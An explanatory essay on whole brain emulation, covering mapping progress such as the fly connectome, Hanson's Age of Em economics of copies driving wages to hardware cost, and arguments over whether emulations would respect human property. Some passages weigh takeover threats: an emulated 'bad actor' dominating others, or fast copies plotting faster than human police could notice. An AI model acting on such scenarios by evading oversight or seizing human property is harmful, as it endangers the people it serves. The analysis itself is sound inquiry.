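# Would digital emulations of human minds cause social or military conflict?

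## What a brain emulation is, and how close one is

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think, work and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, or even faithfully emulated a worm. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what would follow if somebody emulated a person, because the emulation would have that person's skills, attachments and temper, but a computer could copy it, store it and run it many times faster than a living brain.

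If such minds became numerous and did most of the world's work, they would have to share land, property and governments with biological humans, meaning people in ordinary bodies who have not been emulated. Conflict could arise between the two groups, among emulations, or between states competing to get the technology first. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out the scenario in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and much of the later debate is over his claims. "Upload" is an older word for an emulation.

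### From a brain to a program

Hanson's method has three steps. Neuroscientists first study the brain's small parts, which could be synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another), single cells or small clusters of cells. For each kind of part, they find a rule that gives its next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. Next, they take a real brain apart and record the state and connections of every part. Finally, a computer runs all the rules together. Hanson argues that if each rule is good enough, the model will respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, though it won't match in every detail. Hanson's reasons are that physics and biochemistry act locally and that brains keep working through small disturbances. The model would also need some equivalent of eyes, ears and hands, since a mind cut off from the world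 would probably go mad.

Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. Hanson compares emulation to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can do that without knowing why the program works. AI companies instead build large language models, which learn from a great mass of text and have a different architecture from a human brain's.

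Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A model called a "digital brain" may not be an emulation. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), for example, is building a model from magnetic resonance imaging and magnetic recordings of people doing tasks. These non-invasive methods cannot pick out single neurons, so they cannot supply the detail that an emulation needs.

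The debate about conflict does not depend on whether an emulation would feel anything. Hanson argued that an emulation must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), doubts that emulations would be conscious but still expects them to do terrible things to biological humans if their psychology is human.

### Copying, backup and speed

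Most arguments about conflict rest on things software can do that people cannot, the most important of which is copying. A technician could copy the state of one emulation onto new hardware, creating a second mind that is identical at first but diverges as its experiences differ. The copy could start work at once, without a childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware and somebody would pay for it. This is also why Hanson expects wages to fall. Law and custom assume one body per person. As early as 1994, Hanson asked which copies a court should punish for a crime that one of them commits, and what would become of "one man, one vote".

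The same ability makes backups possible. An emulation whose hardware burns loses only what has happened since the last save. Backups make those who can afford them nearly immortal. An emulation can also travel long distances as data. But a thief who steals one copy could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves, a danger no biological human faces. Hanson therefore expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security, and some to prefer a physical skull that destroys itself when anyone breaks in.

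The subjective time an emulation experiences equals calendar time multiplied by its speed relative to a human brain. Hanson's 1994 example was an emulation with a body about 7 millimetres tall, roughly 260 times shorter than a person. Its limbs would move about 260 times faster than a person's, and its brain would keep pace on 16 watts of power. An artificial sun would rise and set for it 260 times each calendar day. *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later and fuller version of the scenario, describes emulations running at up to 1,000 times human speed. At that top speed, an emulation would experience about six weeks in a calendar hour and about two years and nine months in a calendar day. Thirty subjective years, about one human generation, would pass in eleven calendar days.

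Caplan, in another Econlib (2016) post, assumes that emulations live through millennia in one human year, which implies that they run more than 1,000 times as fast as humans. A danger that seems small in any one generation of emulations would then have many generations in which to occur within that year. Hanson answers that the age of emulations might last only a year or two on the calendar, and offers few assurances about what comes after it. Emulations would not reach such speeds at once, though. Hanson notes that the first ones would work beside biological humans and with machines built for a human pace, so much faster hardware might not pay for itself until whole communities of emulations had adopted a faster standard speed.

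### What researchers can map and simulate

In 2008, when whole brain emulation was largely theoretical, University of Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the amount of data researchers can record from living neurons at one time had since grown about a hundredfold. Reconstructing the wiring of one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

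The largest complete brain map so far, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. An international team published it in September 2026, and it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year to image them, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), an announcement from UKRI, Britain's national research funder.

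Within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the wiring did not carry a signal all the way from the senses to the limbs. The fly playing Beat Saber had learned one music track and could not play others. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of each cell. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues published the simplest serious model, based on an earlier map of a female fly. They gave every neuron the same properties and scaled every connection by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they switched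 on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity still spread through the model much as it does in a feeding fly. That is a success for a map with so much missing, but the model covers only a few behaviours, and not flight, courtship or learning.

Researchers can also simulate networks about as large as a human brain, but they don't know how any particular brain is wired or how its cells behave. Fudan University in China ran the best-known simulation in 2024. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) describes how it modeled all 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so some five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. The researchers had no wiring map, so they guessed the connections from a scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show a single cell. They gave each neuron about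 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports a later simulation with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer.

The table compares four animals, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons and UKRI, with the mouse simulation from *CerebroSim*.

| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring map | What models cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about ten animals | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
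| Fruit fly | 166,700, with nerve cord | yes | circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | a cortex of 9 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | none; 1 cubic millimetre scanned, under a millionth of the brain | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly brain that has been mapped. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that scanning a human brain would take one of today's electron microscopes roughly 190,000 years. A newer method, which swells the tissue so that its fine structure is visible under ordinary light microscopes, might cut that to 16,000 years, or to one year with 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory staff. Nobody has yet combined the optics and tissue preparation that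 this lower estimate assumes. The scan would destroy the brain and produce more than two trillion gigabytes of images.

Running the resulting emulation would be easier, but still difficult. The memo estimates that running one emulation at ordinary human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, mostly because the state of every synapse has to be held in memory. At its middle estimate, all the AI chips that forecasters expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. The billions of fast minds in Hanson's scenario would need vastly more hardware.

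Learning may be harder than either. Most current models keep their connection strengths fixed, so they cannot form memories. To find the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, researchers would need to observe the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods with enough resolution to show synapses can be used only once, on dead tissue. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a recognisable person and then gradually change, much as someone does with chronic drug use.

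Forecasts therefore put human emulation decades away. Schons expects a convincing model of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years and guesses at the late 2040s for a human, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Emulations with one person's memories and personality, which Hanson's scenario requires, would come later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away but treats it as a matter of time. Bradley and Saad (2025) are less certain, writing in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that detailed emulations may not be feasible for decades, "if ever".

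### Which comes first, emulation or AI

Hanson's scenario, set out in the 1994 paper *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that emulation would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. In a later post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson described this as the basic premise of the book. He argued that emulations would come first even if they took many centuries, because AI by the usual methods was also on course to take centuries.

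AI has since advanced far faster than emulation. Bradley and Saad contrast the impressive progress of the leading AI companies with the "modest" progress in modelling human brains. The LessWrong memo predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly all mental work) within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. According to the memo, nearly everyone who has thought about the question expects AGI before emulation. Hanson still disagreed in 2024, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an AI safety Q&A page.

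Hanson's defence rests on the variety of mental work as well as the order of arrival. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* argues that neither brains nor artificial software would be best at all of that work. Biological humans lose jobs to software partly because their brains cannot move to better hardware. Emulations could, so they might win back many of the jobs that people had lost. Hanson thought the scenario would remain a useful guide even if emulations earned only a tenth of world income, and raised the estimated chance that it would be one from at least 5 percent to 80 percent. That estimate relies on the expectation that AI would improve by slowly accumulating many specialised tools. It now looks much too high, because several companies are getting results across a wide range of mental work from general-purpose models. If those models come to do nearly all of it for less than the price of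 an emulation's hardware, there may be few jobs left for emulations to win back.

AI might also make emulation arrive sooner, since it could automate parts of the research, as Bradley and Saad point out. The memo estimates that emulation would follow AGI by a year or more, with six months as the very optimistic case. Much of the work is physical and includes slow steps, such as waiting for tissue to absorb chemicals, that greater intelligence can't eliminate. Emulations could therefore exist well before the 2040s, but AI would already have changed the world by then. It has become unlikely that emulations will be the first machines to match human workers and take over an economy that people still run.

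Much of the argument about conflict depends little on when emulations arrive, because it concerns what human-like minds would do once they existed in large numbers. For example, it asks whether copies of one person would side with each other against everyone else, and whether a fast majority would respect the property of a slow minority. The order of arrival matters for arguments that assume emulations would be the cheapest workers available. If AI comes first and does the same work for less, biological humans will have lost their wages before any emulation starts work, and emulations may never earn enough to become the majority.

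## Why emulated workers would push wages down to running costs

Hanson argues that competition among copies would drive an emulation's pay down to roughly the cost of its hardware, energy, cooling and communication. A biological human doing the same job would have to accept the same pay, even if food and housing cost far more. He treats emulations as economic agents who sell their work, borrow money, own property and decide whether to let someone copy them. This forecast about wages appeared in the 1994 essay and became the foundation of *The Age of Em* (2016).

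### The contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay to have her copied. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her favourite painting, and the copy will start from scratch. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends mostly on whether a contract lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard of living.

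If the wage is well above the minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its hardware, repay the loan out of its earnings and still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original or an outside investor, who might take a share of the copy's earnings instead of fixed repayments.

Suppose that an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, including loan repayments, and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. The first copy of a lawyer earns $90,000 a year more than it costs, which it can split with its lender. The second earns almost as much, but each copy adds to the supply of legal work and so lowers the wage. Another copy is still profitable at $50,000, so copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest at which the lawyer would accept another copy, say $15,000. If a different lawyer would accept $11,000, her copies undercut the first lawyer's and the wage falls again. In the end, there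 are more contract lawyers than ever, many of the original ones have lost their work, and copies of a single person make up a large fraction of the profession.

A lawyer might refuse to be copied because her copies would compete with her, but her refusal would keep wages up only if every other capable emulation refused too. Hanson's condition is that enough emulations are willing to be copied that they can't conspire to hold their price. A family of copies might make its decisions about copying centrally and charge more than its running cost for a while, as a software company does to recover its development costs. Once several families can do the same work, each gains by undercutting the others.

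In an ordinary labour market, one person who would draft contracts for a tenth of the going rate takes one job and leaves the rest of the market as it was. An emulation with the same attitude could fill every job in the trade. That is why a few willing people suffice. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson spoke of ten billion humans whom somebody might scan. If only one in ten million were both capable and willing, there would still be 1,000 of them. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that number to be enough: by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. (Low wages would also select for people with unusual values, which matters for what later emulations would want.)

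Bill Woolsey, commenting at Econlib, objected that Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until wages barely support it relies on people's desire for sex, which produces children whether or not anyone needs more workers. Emulations don't reproduce that way, so it isn't clear why a society would fill up with them. In Hanson's argument, profit drives population growth instead. As long as a copy can earn more than it costs to run, somebody can make money by financing it, even if nobody wants its company. When Woolsey asked elsewhere what all these workers would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and buildings.

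The result holds whether or not emulations are free. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects much the same effect on human wages whether emulations are slaves, illegal residents, free workers who face eviction if they miss the rent, or debtors who face repossession. A slave's owner also has to pay its running cost, and gains from adding another slave as long as its work sells for more than it costs to run.

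### Why earlier machines did not have this effect

Wages have risen over the past two centuries even as machines replaced workers. Hanson explains this by separating two effects. A machine replaces the people who used to do its task, but it also makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, cut the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of car designers. So far the second effect has usually been larger, because machines could do only a few tasks well and people could move to the others.

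The IEEE article compares tasks done by humans to land and tasks done by machines to a rising sea. If the land slopes steadily, each rise floods only a narrow strip, meaning machines take over a few tasks at a time. Emulations would flood a wide plateau all at once, because they could do nearly everything a human can. Hanson made the same point in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), an interview for an MIT research group. He said that if emulations are much better than humans at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them.

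The 1994 essay allows for some delay. If emulations lacked good bodies, janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers would. Many near-identical minds might do badly in trades that need fresh ideas, though clients might like their uniformity in contract law. In a trade that no emulation knows, a copy would have to borrow enough to pay for its training as well as its hardware. This would slow the fall in wages but not stop it as long as the trade's wage stayed high enough to repay the loan.

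### The world of *The Age of Em*

In the 2016 book, Hanson asks what sort of society would grow up around this labour market. Most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, at an age when experience has brought them to their peak. Many would exist for only a few hours. An emulation might copy itself at the start of a working day, have the copy do one task, and then end it or retire it to a slow speed. Hanson thinks using such copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, because employers would not pay for rest and leisure.

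The typical emulation would run at 1,000 times human speed, though emulations could run faster. Hanson expects hardware cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to about a million times the human rate. An emulation running ten times as fast would do ten times the work in a calendar hour for about ten times the hardware cost, so speed alone would not make each piece of work cheaper.

Hanson chose 1,000 times human speed so that an emulation could finish its career before its trade became obsolete. Minds grow less flexible as they age, and after about a subjective century an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. At 1,000 times human speed, that century passes in a little over five calendar weeks. Hanson also expects the economy to double about once a month, changing the available jobs as it does, so a much slower emulation's trade would become obsolete in mid-career.

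These emulations would crowd into a few very dense cities, full of computers and cooling pipes, and leave the rest of the Earth to humans for a time. They would do most of their work in virtual reality, but they would run so fast that two of them could meet without noticing a signal delay only if their hardware were within about 15 kilometres of each other.

Hanson estimates that the era would last one or two calendar years, based on the pattern of earlier eras, each faster and shorter than the last. According to the IEEE article, the hunting economy doubled nine times before farming, the farming economy doubled seven times before industry, and the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008. At one doubling a month, ten doublings would take less than a year.

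### What biological humans would live on

Hanson told Klein that all humans would have to retire. A human could still earn something by serving other humans, some of whom might pay extra for a human waiter or musician, but few could earn a wage from emulated customers. Hanson concludes in his book that people without assets, charity or government support would likely starve, in a passage Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* on his blog, Bet On It.

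Caplan disputes much of the book but agrees with this. He asked doctoral students in an exam to suppose that somebody patents a perfect substitute for human labour that costs nothing to copy. According to the answer at Econlib (2013), the patent holder limits supply to keep the price up, so human wages fall but not to zero. When the patent expires, wages fall to zero, total output soars, and the owners of land and capital receive all of it. People with only their labour to sell starve unless charity or taxes support them. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan summed up their shared view in *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who held that growing populations bring rising prosperity.

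The prosperity would come from ownership, because humans would own everything at the start, including the land under the new cities, the power companies and the firms that make hardware or lend money to new copies. Emulations would pay most of their wages to these owners in rent, energy bills and loan repayments. Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income than they do today because there would be so many workers, even though each would be poor. The owners' income would depend on how much of those wages they could collect.

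If an economy doubled every month, $10,000 in a fund that kept pace with it would grow to about $41 million in a year, because twelve doublings multiply the holding by 4,096. Someone who owned nothing to begin with would still own nothing, however much the economy grew. The example assumes that the saver spends none of the money and that nobody taxes or seizes it. It provides no evidence about whether fast, numerous emulations would respect such holdings.

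Hanson does not expect human wealth to keep pace with the economy for long, because humans would choose worse investments than emulations and spend more of their returns. Humans could still grow richer in absolute terms. If the same fund grew at nine-tenths of the economy's rate, it would double 10.8 times in the year and reach about $18 million, but its share of all wealth would fall by more than half. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the human share of income to decline slowly. Caplan expects no decline, because in his version emulations are property and own nothing.

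A 4,096-fold gain might also benefit human owners less than it seems, because most of the extra output would be computers and cooling. An owner could afford vast amounts of computing, but there would be no more beaches or human waiters than before.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a gloomier scenario, in which most humans do no work and scrape by on income from small savings or on state support, unable to afford the medicine and technology around them. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group guide to the book, replies that people with some capital would do quite well if they kept most of it and did not have too many children. The two scenarios differ mainly in how much property each person starts with and how fast it grows. Hanson's claim that humans would be rich is about humans as a group, so it could be true even if many individuals had nothing.

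### Diversifying and insuring

In 1994, Hanson advised people to hold less of their wealth in their own ability to earn. He suggested that they buy mutual funds and real estate, and perhaps sell a fraction of their future wages for other assets. Those who couldn't diversify, he said, should save more. He argued that if most people held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, the rise in their other income would more than make up for their lost wages.

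Most people are far from that position. Hanson concedes on the blog Overcoming Bias that they "don't own much more besides their ability to earn wages", and proposes a form of insurance that uses financial markets instead of an insurance company. It would start with a precise definition of the disaster, for example that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years, before a set date. A fund would buy a mix of shares, bonds and real estate from around the world and split each unit into two certificates, one that becomes the whole unit if the disaster happens and one that becomes the whole unit if it does not. The fund takes no risk by issuing both, because exactly one will pay.

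Workers would buy the first kind of certificate and investors the second. If machines took most jobs by the specified date, the workers would own the assets and could sell them to live on. If not, the investors would own the assets, having bought them at a discount. The price of a worker's certificate, divided by the price of a whole unit, would give a running market estimate of the risk. As the date approached, workers would switch to certificates with later dates.

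Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 percent annual risk would cost about $300 a year. A fair contract at that price pays out about $30,000, or one year's wages. That would be plenty if the assets then doubled every month, but at an ordinary growth rate it would support someone for only about a year. Hanson also admits he has never persuaded anyone to set up such a scheme, and thinks regulators may forbid selling such certificates to workers. He told Klein that once emulations appeared the change could take as little as five years, so people should prepare before there are clear signs.

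### Could the economy double every month?

Much of the optimism about human owners depends on the growth rate. One of Hanson's arguments that the economy would double monthly starts from how long factories take to copy themselves. In a passage quoted by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that today's factories and machine shops take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity, variety and value to those they contain. The economy now grows much more slowly, partly because new workers take about twenty years to raise and train. If factories could make the workers too, that delay would disappear.

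A second argument comes from history. According to the IEEE article, world output doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, a 60-fold speedup. The earlier change from hunting to farming had made growth about 250 times faster. Hanson concludes that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. The article's figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60), which includes a month but not a week.

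Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" at Econlib (2016). A machine shop may be able to copy its machines in two months, but the copies need a building, and zoning approval can take longer than that. Caplan expects hundreds of such bottlenecks, including regulation, natural resources and any essential task that emulations do badly, which humans would have to do at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate, and put the chance of monthly doubling at about one in a million even if emulations exist. A later Bet On It post, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, also rules out annual doubling.

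Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that cleared the obstacles to an emulation economy could quickly dominate the rest, so each has a strong reason to clear them. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan answered that those models were never meant for such a case, and that monthly doubling, which would multiply output almost 17 million times in two years, requires people to overcome bottlenecks at an accelerating rate.

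Caplan has the stronger case on the monthly figure. Two past jumps are a small sample, and they took centuries or millennia to complete. The historical method has also failed one test. Hanson's earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, cited a projection from past growth whose median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. The forecast had wide uncertainty, but no such change has happened. Caplan's near-certainty that growth could not even double is harder to defend. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that, in a wide range of models, growth would rise dramatically if production were fully automated, so that machines could make more machines.

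### What remains if growth is slow

The wage argument needs much less than monthly doubling. Hanson's earlier paper shows this with a standard growth model, in which total output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and training. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson defines labour as the sum of human workers and the machines that can replace them. Investors will buy whichever kind of computer earns more, so once machine workers are worth building, they must earn the same return as ordinary computers of the same price. A human who does the same work as a machine worker gets the same wage, which falls as fast as the price of computers if interest rates are steady.

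Under cautious assumptions, including computer prices that halve every two years, economic output in the model doubles every 16 years before machines can replace workers and every 18 months afterwards. Over ten years at the faster rate, the economy grows about a hundredfold while the wage falls to about 1/32 of its starting level. The wage falls because machines are a cheap substitute for workers, and it would keep falling under slower growth as long as hardware kept getting cheaper.

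The effect of a bottleneck on wages depends on what is scarce. If land or another resource that can't be expanded quickly is scarce, each worker has less to work with as more workers are added. The research group Epoch AI gives this as a reason why AI that can do every job might push wages below what a human needs to live. This kind of bottleneck slows growth and makes wages fall further.

If a task that only biological humans can do limits production, wages for that task rise. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". In a variant of Hanson's model where a small set of jobs remains for humans alone, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with the economy. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, partly because output per worker grows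 so much. Hanson's prediction for humans therefore holds only if emulations replace them in nearly all the work that customers will pay for.

Hardware could be scarce too. If one emulation needed at least 10,000 of today's AI chips, as estimated, running it would cost more than any ordinary salary. Until that cost fell below a human wage, emulations would take only the few jobs that paid enough, and most humans would keep theirs. Slow progress in hardware could delay the fall in wages, perhaps for decades, but copying would still push wages down to running costs once hardware became cheap.

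Slow growth does much more to weaken the claim that modest savings would make a human rich. The table shows what $10,000 becomes if it grows as fast as the economy and the owner spends nothing. For Caplan's "few extra percentage-points", it uses a growth rate three points above the present one.

| Growth of the economy | $10,000 after one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month (*The Age of Em*) | $41 million | the era has ended |
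| Doubling every 18 months (Hanson's model) | $15,900 | about $1 million |
| Three points faster than today (Caplan) | $10,800 | $21,000 |
| Doubling every 15 years (today) | $10,500 | $15,900 |

In the first row, almost anyone with savings is financially safe within months. In the third, someone who loses their salary and has $10,000 in the bank runs out of money within the year, and only people who were already wealthy could live on their returns. Most people who now work for a living would then gain nothing.

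Slow growth would also weaken Hanson's reason for expecting such fast minds. If the economy took ten years to double, an emulation running at ten times human speed could finish a career of a hundred subjective years before its trade had changed much. Employers might still want faster workers for other reasons, but far fewer generations of emulations could pass in a calendar year than Hanson and Caplan assumed.

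## The case that human-like minds would live in peace with people

If emulations do nearly all the work, biological humans will live on rent, dividends and savings. Their safety will then depend on whether the emulations, who would be more numerous and think much faster, leave them and their property alone. Some writers think the emulations probably would, because they would be people. These writers claim only that emulations would be no more prone to attack biological humans than biological humans are to attack one another.

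Several arguments support this view. People often treat them as one, but an objection that refutes one may not refute the others. One argument is about what individuals want, another is about how hard it is to turn a society against some of its own members, and a third is about what the attackers would lose. Hanson also claims more broadly that shared law keeps the peace better than shared values do.

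### Ordinary motives

The simplest argument is that most people don't want to destroy others, so copies of them wouldn't either. Wong (2024) makes this argument in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written on behalf of Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research. Wong is almost certain that no emulation will take over or destroy the world.

Wong argues that being software would do little to help someone with bad intentions. Such a person could live indefinitely, but people rarely stay angry for more than a few days, and would rather enjoy themselves than spend centuries plotting against humanity. Duplication wouldn't make the plotter cleverer, since a hundred copies of someone who doesn't understand nuclear physics still don't understand it. Millions of copies would also need so much power and hardware that they would attract attention, except perhaps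 inside one of the few very large data centres, which Wong says are under constant watch.

Wong's argument about motives is strong, because an emulation would start with the attachments and scruples of the person scanned. The arguments about copying and speed are weaker. A hundred copies can each study a different subject. Boredom may prevent a grudge from lasting centuries, but a plot doesn't have to last that long. At 1,000 times human speed, a month of planning takes about 43 minutes of ordinary time, so human police and courts would have little time to notice it. Large purchases of hardware would also stand out less in an economy made up mostly of computers.

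Speakers at an earlier Carboncopies workshop were less confident. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that the foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, asked whether a single emulated "bad actor" might dominate everyone else. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, raised the possibility of very capable emulations that "aren't quite human", which Wong's argument wouldn't cover. He suggested that giving up part of one's humanity might bring some advantage.

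It also attributes violence to unusually malicious individuals, but people with ordinary motives have fought wars and seized their neighbours' land. Hanson's version of the claim allows for this. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he calls emulations "psychologically human" and expects them to handle hierarchy, group divisions and coalition politics much as people do. If he is right, predicting whether emulations would fight requires knowing when human groups attack each other.

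### Short people and tall people

In the 1994 essay, Hanson considers the fear that emulations might refuse to repay their loans and seize other property by force. He compares them with grown children, who could refuse to repay student loans or fund their parents' state pensions, and with short people, who could rise up and kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, but these groups rarely try.

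Hanson gives two reasons for short people not to kill the tall. The first is that doing so would show that one part of society can safely turn on another, and blond people might be next, so a short blond person would have good reason not to join in. The second is that short people have tall friends.

Hanson's 2009 post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applies the same reasoning to retirees. Workers could rob or kill them and save the cost of supporting them. But organising this would be expensive, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would also make it easier to do again, so everyone would have more to fear. Well-integrated retirees would hear of the plan early and could retaliate against whoever proposed it, suggest a different victim, or fight. Their children and business partners would suffer too.

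A reader of the post objected that genocide has not been rare in the past 200 years, but Hanson's claim is narrower. He expects peace between groups whose members live, work and trade together, which can be tested against the history of human groups. His 1994 essay accepts that violence is more common between groups that live apart, as when neighbouring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments run by others, or slaves rebel.

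The comparison with height makes peace look easier than it would be. Height varies continuously, and no country has separate districts or courts for short and tall people, whereas it is usually clear whether someone has a biological body. Retirees are a closer match, since they own a good deal and do no work. But workers expect to grow old, so a rule against robbing retirees protects their own future, and emulations would lack this reason to protect biological humans because they would not expect to become them.

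Hanson (2016) partly answers this in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*. He expects ageing emulations to retire too, at a slower speed. They would face many of the same dangers as humans, and he expects them to be humans' allies in keeping society stable. A working emulation that helped to rob slow property owners would set a bad precedent for its own retirement. But even if the worker were only weeks from retiring, it would experience those weeks as decades and might not plan that far ahead. Copies made for a single task, which end when it is done, would have no retirement to protect.

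### Shared courts, banks and contracts

Emulations might also leave human property alone because seizing it would endanger their own. Suppose a human family owns the land under a cooling plant, and emulations lease the land and run the plant with a bank loan. A government of emulations then cancels the family's title. The tenants no longer pay rent, but the bank now has reason to fear that the government will cancel its loans next, and emulations with savings there have reason to fear for their deposits. If lenders become afraid to lend, emulations will find it harder to borrow money for hardware. Seizing human property would be much less risky for emulations if separate courts and registers handled only that property.

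Shared institutions could also make emulations repay their debts. In 1994 Hanson suggested that lenders could turn away any emulation if another copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to a whole family of copies at once. Either way, one copy's default would damage the others' credit, so they would have a reason to stop it from defaulting. Hanson adds that the law would have to permit such terms.

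Hanson later extended the idea to contracts between generations, in an exchange with the philosopher David Chalmers about machines far more intelligent than people. *Chalmers Reply #2* recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations can save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of weakening every other contract they relied on. Hanson admits that this is "not guaranteed to work" in every scenario, but thinks it is easier and safer than trying to prove that no future machine could have harmful values.

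A reader commenting on the post points out a gap in the argument. A hundred trillion machines might vote to remove oxygen from the air, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires, and subsidise everyone alive at the time who needed to breathe. Anyone born later would have to buy oxygen at the market price. The machines would have stolen nothing and broken no contract. Fear for one's own property discourages theft, but it does less to stop a majority from changing the law in a way that harms only the minority.

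Property rights also have to be enforceable. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if that time were easy to steal. Courts can do little for a victim who can neither stop a theft nor trace it. Emulations would have even more reason than humans to want secure computers, because they would run on them.

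### Why Hanson puts law before values

In 2009 Hanson argued that people who worry about future robots should care more about whether robots and humans accept the same law than about what the robots want. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would look for friends, low prices and safety from theft rather than start by surveying the inhabitants' values. Retirees can live comfortably among people with very strange tastes if the law that protects them is the same law the inhabitants use among themselves.

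*Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) divides the fear of robots into three fears that people also have about foreigners. The first is a dislike of strangers, which Hanson thinks humans evolved when they could keep the peace only with people they knew. The second is that richer strangers will outbid us for scarce things such as houses with sea views. The third is war and theft. Hanson thinks differing values matter mainly for the first. They might even ease the second, since strangers who preferred mountains would leave the sea views to us. To prevent war and theft, people use trade, contracts and treaties, which work between parties who can understand and predict each other. These rely much more on commitments and monitoring than on sympathy.

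Emulations would have human tastes, which could bring them into conflict with people, but they would spend their leisure in virtual reality, where a sea view costs almost nothing. Hanson expects that they could easily buy the rest of the Earth but wouldn't bother, so long as their cities had enough energy, raw materials and cooling. The amount of land left for humans would depend on how large those cities grow.

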